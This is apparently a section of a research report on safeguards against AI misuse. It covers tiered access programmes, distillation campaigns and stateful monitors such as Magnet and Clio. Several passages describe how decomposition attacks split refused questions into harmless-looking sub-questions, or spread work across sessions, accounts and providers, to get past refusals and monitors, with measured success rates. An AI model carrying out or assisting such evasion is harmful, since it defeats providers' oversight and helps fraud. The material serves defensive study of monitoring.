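The alternative is to check the claim. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters. Organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which lets them do work that Fable blocks. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on who sends it.

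*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work" because cybersecurity is dual-use. Since October, the programme has had three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), only organisations can obtain Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks, and each higher tier has fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security.

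Approved customers must still follow the full usage policy, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Business customers outside the programme can get limited access to Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and restricts what they can ask for.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders. The article's writer, a security researcher, had been through Anthropic's process and described being blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon. Outside cybersecurity, OpenAI's usage policies allow exceptions for particular partners, each limited to an approved use.

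Vetting gives the provider evidence that the request doesn't contain. An employer can confirm that someone works in its security team, and identity checks can help a provider connect accounts. But identity only partly indicates purpose. LKM, the agency behind the invented local news sites, was a real advertising company and might well have passed a check confirming that. An approved customer can also have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Vetting has to happen before an emergency, since a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved.

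### Who benefits

These programmes mainly protect people whom an attacker could harm only with AI help that is restricted, such as the patients of a hospital whose network has an undiscovered flaw. They protect even these people only to the extent that the attacker can't get equivalent help from a less restricted model.

Keeping Mythos from fraudsters does almost nothing for their victims. The scam networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) used ChatGPT mainly for writing and translation, so a fraudster who has Fable would hardly need Mythos.

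Rules about content also miss most stalking. A filter on hacking might protect some victims by stopping someone from building spyware. But confirmed spyware was rare in the study by Freed and colleagues, and abusers far more often tracked victims through ordinary location services. An abuser who already has his partner's password may only want a model to sort through her messages or work out her routine from her posts.

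A provider could in principle extend vetting to translation, email and search, but well over a billion people use AI, and nearly all of those who want a translation have an honest reason. The checks would also shut out some of the people they were meant to protect. A woman trying to find a tracking app on her phone without her partner knowing would have to prove who she is before she could ask a chatbot for help.

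## How harmless-looking requests add up to an attack

A translated sales email harms nobody until the fraudster has people to send it to and a web page for those who reply. Aggregation occurs when many requests together cause harm that none would cause alone. It takes three forms: a user can combine different answers, a user can obtain one permitted answer in great quantity, or people can divide the work among several models or helpers.

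### Pieces that combine

Let $T$ be the set of pieces that a harmful project needs. For the fraudster who claims to sell booking software, it might contain a list of dental practices, a persuasive email, a translation and a web page. Let $A_i$ be the pieces that the model supplies in its answer to request $i$. After $n$ requests, harm becomes possible if

$$A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n \supseteq T, \qquad \text{although no single } A_i \supseteq T.$$

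No single answer covers the whole list, but together they do. A stateless filter checks one $A_i$ at a time and never the union, so it can classify every answer correctly and still fail to detect the project. The order of the requests doesn't affect the result, and the fraudster could ask for the web page in March and the email in June.

The fraudster needs all four pieces, so in principle the provider has to withhold only one. Withholding a piece helps if it is rare and honest customers seldom want it, but none of these four is like that. The real software firm needs all of them too, so the answers it receives also cover $T$, and even a provider that remembered every request would learn only that fraud was possible. The fraudster also needs things that no model supplies, such as a bank account to receive the money, and the provider does not see those.

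### How much a harmless answer gives away

The covering definition treats a piece of knowledge as something a person either has or lacks, but people often half-know things. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured the degree. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question but answers harmless questions on related subjects. Someone who reads those answers may become more confident about the forbidden one. If $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability that the asker gives to the correct forbidden answer at the start, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability at the end, then

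$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm reflects how many times more confident the asker has become. The multiplier in front keeps the result small unless the asker ends up fairly sure. A person who goes from 10% to 90% and a person who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% have both become nine times as confident. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 for the first person and 0.02 for the second, who is still very unsure of the answer.

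The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model asked a larger one related sub-questions, then tried the original question again. Meta's Llama Guard filtered the larger model's inputs and outputs. In biology, the more successful of two small models achieved an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 when it used a standard jailbreaking technique. The filter also raised fewer flags per attempt (0.34 compared with 1.15), and attempts typically took six exchanges. In chemistry, the same model's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

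Glukhov and colleagues then asked what it would take to guarantee that leakage stays low. If the provider limits each answer to an expected leakage of $\varepsilon$, the total over $k$ answers satisfies

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + D$$

where $D$ accounts for answers that depend on one another, and is zero if they don't. The allowance therefore has to shrink as the number of questions grows. To guarantee a total of no more than 1 over 100 independent questions, the provider must hold each answer to 0.01.

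A provider can limit average leakage by sending the real answer only some of the time and a blank the rest. If the limit is 0.01 and the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 on average, the provider could send real answers with probability 0.01/0.5, or 2%. Glukhov and colleagues prove that usefulness to honest customers falls in the same proportion wherever the provider applies this safeguard. They also prove that, under any method that meets the limit, an answer can be very useful only if the honest customer wants to know something different from the forbidden answer, or if it makes the would-be attacker more confident of something permitted.

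The proof concerns a worst-case guarantee from a provider that treats each conversation separately. It doesn't require commercial services to answer only one question in fifty, which none would do. A provider that remembered earlier questions could save its blank responses for customers who seemed to be getting close to a forbidden answer, but it would need a list of forbidden questions and some idea of what each customer already believed. Privacy researchers had met a similar problem. Deleting names from a dataset did not make people anonymous, because a combination of the remaining facts could still identify someone.

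The measure suits knowledge that is dangerous in itself. It has little bearing on the fraudster, who isn't trying to learn any forbidden fact.

### One message, many times

Some harms need no new pieces, only more of the same one. Suppose that a fraudulent message succeeds once in 1,000 tries and then yields $2,000. Its expected return is $2. If $p$ is the success rate, $V$ the yield and $c$ the full cost of a message, the expected profit on $N$ messages is

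$$N(pV - c)$$

| Cost per message | Cost of 1,000 messages | Expected return | Expected profit | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 cent | $10 | $2,000 | $1,990 | 1 in 200,000 |

The message is equally persuasive in both rows. A fraud that was not worth attempting at $5 a message pays well at one cent, and would still pay if the messages were a hundred times less effective. Cheaper messages also make it worthwhile to target people with less money. If one message in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster who spends $5 a message must take an average of $5,000 from each victim to break even, while one who spends a cent needs only $10.

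These figures are invented, and $c$ has to include every cost, including addresses, sending, and the time staff spend on people who reply. A model that writes for free won't make the fraud profitable if the other costs still come to $3 a message. The scam operations in Cambodia employed people to deal with their targets, which suggests that labour remained a real expense. The success rate may also fall as recipients grow used to such messages. Still, a content rule can't detect the fraud, since the thousandth email is no worse than the first. The software firm also benefits from sending cheap messages in bulk, so volume alone doesn't identify a fraudster.

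### The mass extraction of Claude's answers

In the largest published example of harm caused by the number of requests, the victim is an AI developer and the method is distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The company objects when competitors covertly use fake accounts to copy Claude's capabilities this way.

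In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At their peak, the exchanges reached nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to help train its Qwen models.

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported earlier figures from a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with that of the later figures, so the totals cannot be added together. The figure of 3,500 accounts does not cover the whole campaign, since one pool alone held nearly 5,000.

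No single answer in such a collection is worth much. In its February post, Anthropic gives an example prompt, modelled on earlier campaigns by other Chinese companies, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic concedes that this "may seem benign on its own", and it saw a pattern only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) similarly described the Alibaba campaign as working through "innocuous interactions". That slightly understates how suspicious the requests were, since the operators added the same instruction to each one to make Claude write out its reasoning. At the peak, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, which a busy company's software might also produce.

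Unlike fraudulent emails, each of which can ruin somebody on its own, training examples do nothing until someone trains a model on them. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either. If that is right, a reviewer could read every answer and still not see the danger.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists Alibaba among six companies that distilled American models. But it dates Alibaba's activity to late 2025, before the months that Anthropic counted, so it supports the general accusation more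 than the figure of 151 million.

China's commerce ministry disputes such accusations and denies that distillation is an attack. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's September report, carried the ministry's reply to similar announcements from the United States. A spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the campaign would have broken its terms whatever the requests contained.

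The case is a poor guide to how well providers protect other people, because Anthropic was itself the target and had a strong commercial reason to search its records.

### Work divided among models and people

A user can also spread a project over several services. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* found that people can achieve harmful results far more often by combining models than by using any one of them, even when each model is safe by itself.

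Memory is less useful to a provider when the fraudster splits requests between companies. Under the covering definition, a provider that keeps all its answers can check whether they add up to $T$. But if the fraudster gets the email from one company's model and the web page from another's, neither company's records add up to $T$, however long it keeps them.

The dating-app studio that ran thousands of AI personas divided its work among three models. Claude held the conversations. A small model from another developer suggested replies for gig workers to send and scored the attractiveness of faces, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. A company that saw only the picture requests would have seen something like ordinary design work. Anthropic had more evidence because it saw the conversations, and it shared the relevant details with the other providers.

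Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, divided a distillation campaign in a similar way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers gave security exercises to another American developer's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Grading is an ordinary task that teachers request every day. The three US agencies say that Chinese companies deliberately spread their operations across providers to avoid detection at any single point, and they advise American companies to pool their evidence. Pooling evidence reduces privacy. Using separate identities with one provider can also keep its records from showing the whole operation, much as using separate services does.

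### Measuring uplift

Even when a set of answers covers $T$, the person might have managed without them. Uplift is the difference the model makes. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth, which helps describe a case but doesn't produce a number.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, did produce one. They assume an attacker with two models: a weak one that will answer anything, and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. For a set of harmful tasks $H$, they define

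$$\text{uplift}(H) = r_{\text{attack}}(H) - r_{\text{weak}}(H)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone.

The definition is only informative if the tasks are too hard for the weak model and harmful enough that the strong one refuses them. The tasks in existing tests were often neither. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection that Glukhov and colleagues drew theirs from. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that the model will answer directly, and Brown and colleagues found that splitting such questions made the results worse.

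They therefore built a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, named after safeguards that judge a user's requests together. They started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept those that three strong models that did not refuse answered the same way, that safety-trained Claude models refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The attacker could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The biology scores of five strong models show how much performance depended on refusals.

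| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct through sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Sub-questions helped most with GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly. They added little with o3-mini, which mostly answered anyway. GPT-5 was still somewhat cautious with the sub-questions, answering only 48.3% of them. The uplift was smaller for the cybersecurity questions.

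The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% is larger than the uplift, which is measured from the weak model's score. That score was close to what guessing would produce, while GPT-5's direct score was lower because refusals count as wrong answers. The researchers also discarded questions that weak models could answer, which favours a high figure. The result shows that splitting a request can get round a refusal, but it doesn't measure how much models add to harmful projects in general. Developers have since replaced all five strong models.

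Individual sub-questions were also harder to detect than jailbreak prompts. The researchers measured how often Llama Guard ranked a prompt from a refused question as more dangerous than one from an acceptable question. Random guessing would score 0.50. The filter scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on sub-questions, and training it on examples of both raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The acceptable prompts came from the older set of questions on hazardous subjects, so the filter had to separate two similar kinds of prompt. It might detect the same sub-questions more easily among everyday requests.

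### When the pieces are freely available

If every piece is already in a library or on the web, a model seems to add nothing by supplying it. Let $K$ be what a person knows or can easily find. The model's answers matter only if they contain pieces of $T$ missing from $K$. If $K$ already covers $T$, refusing to answer protects nobody.

This objection fits some real cases well. Brown and colleagues open with the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, leaving one person dead and seven injured. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They present this as a harmful task divided into innocent-looking queries, and it may be one. But a search engine would have answered the fireworks question just as well, so the case is weak evidence of uplift.

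The objection also applies to their benchmark. Its correct answers were the ones three models agreed on, and two of those models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are free to download. An attacker who could run either one would have gained little from GPT-5 on these questions. The paper reports similar uplift when other open models replaced the weak model, but the figures still depend on the attacker not having the best freely available models.

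Brown and colleagues reply that faster computation and access to tools or data count as uplift, although neither adds a fact to $K$. Suppose an attacker has a perfect copy of the provider's model but can run it only on a home computer, at about one word-fragment a second, while the provider's machines produce a hundred a second. A task that takes the provider an hour would take the attacker more than four days. The provider may also have connected its model to search tools or private data that the attacker can't copy.

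Assembly can be a contribution too. A library may hold every piece of $T$ but no list of which pieces those are. In the benchmark, splitting the questions better and into more parts raised the attack's score with o3 from 52.0% to 68.8%. The strong model was the same, and the model that split the questions still couldn't answer them, so choosing better questions accounted for much of the gain. The attacker's own model did the splitting and assembling in that experiment, but a general-purpose model that plans a whole project for its user does that work as well.

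A model can make fraud profitable without supplying any secret information, so the objection is mostly irrelevant to fraud. Anyone can find a sample sales email, and a patient person with a dictionary can translate it. But when a model cuts the cost of doing so from $5 to one cent, an expected loss of $3 a message becomes an expected profit of $1.99.

But this reply can apply too broadly. If saving time counts as uplift, spreadsheets and email provide it too, and few people would blame their makers for every fraud that uses them. The size of the uplift also depends on what the person would otherwise have used. A fraudster who already has a good downloaded model running on a rented machine may gain almost nothing.

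## Monitoring one account over time

Stateful monitoring judges a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues built their benchmark to test this kind of defence. Its record may cover one conversation or months of activity on an account. A longer record makes it harder for a fraudster to hide a project by spreading it out over time, but it also holds more information about the honest software firm.

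### Rereading a conversation as it grows

The simplest stateful monitor tracks a single conversation. Each time the user makes a request, a second model processes all the requests so far and assesses where they are heading. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small, cheap models could do this job. Its dataset contains 4,634 tasks, including jobs for AI agents, requests for images and ordinary questions, each paired with a version split into harmless-looking steps. These decomposition attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, now an old model, 87% of the time on average.

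A small monitor with a carefully written prompt reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks and searched automatically for ways past it. They concluded that guarding against split-up attacks is "surprisingly easy".

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as success. The test counted any alarm raised by the time the harm became achievable, even one on the user's first message. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured when alarms came on the same dataset's agent tasks, 582 harmful and 583 harmless. They counted an alarm as timely only if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits at message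 25 to sending a phishing email and finishes stealing the data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be based on almost no evidence, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the theft.

| What the monitor does | Attacks flagged at any time | Attacks flagged in time, and not too early |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the latest message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
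| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out relevant passages, then judges those | 93.2% | 49.5% |

These figures come from monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 and allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the most favourable alarm level separately for each column. Memory clearly helped the monitors notice attacks, but nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. This is a problem for providers because preparation is the part of a fraud that looks most like honest work. Even when the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it arrived, most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. One Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages, so real conversations may give different results.

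More context can also clear an innocent user. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared a detector that saw each message alone with the same detector reading everything the user had written so far. A conversation was flagged if any one message looked suspicious. Reading the history cut the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged from 51% to 22%, and the share of harmful ones missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. The test covered jailbreaks, which are often oddly worded, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary business requests.

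A monitor that rereads everything after each of 50 equally long messages processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages, unless it can reuse its earlier work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that avoids this rereading. The probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity at each word fragment and updates a running score. When set to flag at most 5% of a group of difficult but harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate model that read the text. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor reduced the service's output by only 0.6%.

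The probe's training and test passages were labelled by the same method, which probably improved its test results. It covers only hacking, and using it requires access to the model's internals. Alfano and colleagues had that access because they work for Reflection AI, which built the model they tested it on.

All these monitors start over with each new conversation. A fraudster can ask for the email on Monday and for the web page in a new chat on Tuesday.

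### How much a fresh session helps

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by starting new sessions. They had experts divide two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into parts. They then submitted the parts in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a separate session with no shared history. They ran every combination 20 times on each of nine models, for 1,080 runs.

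On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all its parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation and 37.4% when they were split across separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts were spread further apart. This is probably because a model can sometimes recognise the project when it has all the parts in view, which it doesn't in separate sessions.

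The averages combine very different results from different models. Splitting the work made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced neither of the phishing kit's two main parts in any run. A run counted as a success if it met half the items on a checklist, so some successes were incomplete kits. The experiment shows that forgetting between sessions can help an attacker, but two projects are too few to say how much it helps in general.

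### Recording what an account has obtained

Isak and Dressman's proposed detector is also called Magnet. Its record covers an account's whole history but lists only the components the account has obtained. The detector works in four steps.

1. Experts list the types of attack they want to detect and the components each one requires.
2. After each session, a model reads what the assistant produced and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The result for session $j$ is a row of binary digits, or vector, $v_j$.
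3. The system combines the vectors with the logical operation OR, which gives a 1 wherever at least one session has a 1:
$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$
4. If $V$ contains at least a set share of the components for any attack, the system flags the account.

Take an attack with five components and an account with three sessions:

| | Vector | Components held |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 10000 | 1 of 5 |
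| Session 2 | 00100 | 1 of 5 |
| Session 3 | 00010 | 1 of 5 |
| Account | 10110 | 3 of 5 |

No session covers more than 20% of the attack, but the account as a whole covers 60%. The system would flag the account at a threshold of 60% but not at 80%. If the user repeated the second session a hundred times, the account's vector would stay the same.

The model in step 2 ignores the user's stated purpose. Isak and Dressman exclude it because anyone can make up an innocent purpose, whereas an email or web page either exists or doesn't. This protects the detector from lies, but it also discards the careless admissions that exposed many of the operations OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. They suggest tracking intent separately, so a provider could use both signals.

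The evaluation compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other reduced the user's history to the 20 messages that most resembled known attacks, then used a model to make a single judgment. The overall score reported is F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct | F1 |
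|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95.5% (worked out from F1) | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. The percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. If that was the split, Magnet caught 126 attacks and the compressed history caught 121, only five fewer.

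Isak and Dressman's results only partly support their argument that compression fails when an attacker buries the important messages. Adding harmless sessions did little damage to any of the detectors. Copying one attack session 25 times, so that the copies crowded out everything else, lowered the compressed history's catch rate from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. At 15 copies, though, the compressed history caught more than Magnet, 71% against 62%. Under the OR rule, copies can't remove a component, so Magnet's decline must have had another cause, perhaps the model that labels the sessions.

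The method covers only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. It also assumes that the attacker uses one account. A fraudster with several could spread the components across them, so that each account shows only a few and looks innocent.

### Honest businesses with the same components

The 336 scenarios don't show how often Magnet flags an honest business that needs the same components as a criminal, which anyone deciding whether to use it would want to know. The harmless half consists of failed attack attempts and randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Most people in those conversations aren't assembling anything that resembles an attack, and the failed attempts are easy to clear because the components are missing.

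The dental software firm would be much harder to judge. Suppose an expert lists five components for an email fraud: a set of contacts, a persuasive message, a translation, a web page and a payment form. The firm and the fraudster both ask for all five, so both get the vector 11111, which doesn't record whether the software exists.

This gets worse over time because every component an account obtains stays on its list permanently. Suppose an honest customer's sessions each have a 1% chance of producing any given component, independently of the others. After $n$ sessions, the chance of having obtained that component is $1 - 0.99^n$. The chance of having obtained at least three of the five is about 4.5% after 20 sessions and 98% after 200. A provider could let old entries expire, but then a patient fraudster could wait for them to disappear. A business that serves thousands of people through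 a single account would fill its list even faster.

The best available evidence on legitimate activity that resembles an attack comes from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* by Azarafrooz (2026), whose work inspired the compressed-history detector in the Magnet comparison. The tests included 14 of these look-alikes and 14 plainly harmless scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately wrongly flagged 64% of the look-alikes and 21% of the plainly harmless scenarios. One that read the full record flagged half of the look-alikes and none of the plainly harmless scenarios. The most accurate of the three detectors kept only the 50 most telling fragments and flagged 21% of the look-alikes.

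Each group has 14 scenarios, so one case changes the figure by seven percentage points. The gap between the groups is still large enough to suggest that a false-alarm rate measured on random chats will greatly underestimate the rate for businesses like the dental firm.

### Summaries for investigators

A detector that works from a fixed list of schemes can't find one that nobody thought to include. Anthropic has tried to address this by having models summarize large numbers of conversations for staff to read.

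*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and description. Staff can browse the groups without knowing in advance what they are looking for. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In general research, Clio hides small groups so that nobody can identify a particular person. For safety work, Anthropic removes that protection, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

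In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy. Investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other filters. They had flagged people who wanted help with job applications, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss rare behaviour, however serious, because it looks for patterns that recur across many conversations. A lone fraudster's conversations might never form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that a suspicious group can contain innocent people, so Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts for appearing in one.

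The second system concentrates on individual users. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button might be part of testing a website or part of a "click farm" that cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to tell them apart. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments). In another pass, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites interactions, so that a reviewer can check the originals along with a random sample.

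This approach can catch misuse that the system's instructions don't mention, as it did when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Staff who compared individual summaries with the original text judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on each user as a whole harder to measure. They call these reports highly reliable but give no false-alarm rate.

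An accurate summary can also repeat a user's convincing lie. The fraudster's summary might describe a small company that sells booking software to dentists abroad, and a reviewer who read it would see no reason to open the file.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if offenders are rare. Imagine a service with 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to offenders. A detector catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

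$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950 \text{ true alarms}$$
$$0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 = 99{,}990 \text{ false alarms}$$

Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an offender. Catching every offender would add only 50 true alarms and would not reduce the number of false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 10,500, a rate roughly a hundred times lower than 1%.

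The outcome depends heavily on how common the offence is. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to offenders, $s$ the share of offenders caught and $f$ the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If one account in ten broke the rule, 91% of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be actual violators. The detector might therefore work well against fake accounts when they are common, but badly against a rare kind of fraud.

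Test scores can hide this because researchers usually include a far higher share of attacks than a real service would see. If Magnet's 336 scenarios did split evenly, it wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. At that rate, it would find 750 offenders among the 10 million accounts and wrongly flag about 357,000 other people, and its F1 score would fall from 84% to less than 1%. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate ten times lower would produce over 35,000 false alarms. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, which would mean a million false alarms on this service.

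The more often an account is checked, the more likely it is to trigger an alarm at least once. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safety classifiers were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If the chance were 5% in each session, independently of the others, 92% of customers would trigger a classifier at least once in 50 sessions. This does little harm if the only consequence is that an older model answers, but a rule that banned customers at the first alarm would remove nearly all of them.

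### Reviewing accounts in stages

A provider can't ban 100,940 accounts to remove 950 offenders, and it can't have staff read every file either. At 20 minutes each, the files would take one person almost 17 years. The practical answer is to use a cheap check on everyone, a more careful one on the accounts it flags, and people for what remains. Suppose each later stage keeps 90% of the offenders it sees and 1% of the honest accounts:

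| Stage | Accounts examined | Offenders still flagged | Honest accounts still flagged | Flagged accounts that belong to offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 10,000,000 | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Closer automatic review | 100,940 | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Human review | 1,855 | 770 | 10 | 99% |

The work now takes one staff member less than four months, and the provider wrongly bans about ten customers. But 230 of the 1,000 offenders escape, compared with 50 if the provider acts on every first alarm.

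These figures assume that the stages make errors independently. If all three relied only on which components an account had obtained, the dental firm would fail each one. Later reviewers therefore need different evidence. They might check whether the company exists, how long it has traded and whether anyone has complained, much as OpenAI's investigators looked for bar licences when examining the fake law firms.

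OpenAI reviews accounts in a similar order. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes automated systems that look for suspicious content and behaviour, and trained staff who then examine the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. Staff can dismiss a case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user, and users can appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes automated detection, human review and appeals for its policies in general, and adds that reports from outsiders can also start a case. Neither page gives an error rate for any stage.

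Developers can also impose sanctions in stages. Before releasing its computer-use tool, Anthropic gave itself the option to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Losing one tool harms an innocent customer less than losing the whole account.

Appeals give a partial view of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, and 0.4% of all bans were reversed. Neither figure is the false-alarm rate, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal, and offenders who expect to lose have little reason to try. The ban total also covers every ground for a ban, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't show how well the company identifies fraudsters who resemble ordinary customers.

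Reviewers can examine an account's history only while the provider still has it. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep none of their prompts or answers. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models and required 30 days' storage because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the requirement had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and the company withdrew it less than three months after the launch.

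OpenAI kept its no-storage option and accepted having less history to check for misuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), it acknowledged that its safeguards for customers using this option judged each interaction individually. It was testing a replacement, Private Safety Processing, designed to find patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September. If it works as intended, a reviewer will receive a warning about an account but won't be able to read the conversations that triggered it, which will make it harder to tell a fraudster from a software firm.

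## Connecting accounts and companies, and the cost to privacy

When a fraudster uses one account to request the email for a scam and another to request the web page, each account's history looks like a small, ordinary task. To see the whole scam, the provider needs linkage, meaning evidence that the accounts belong to the same person or group.

### What ties accounts together

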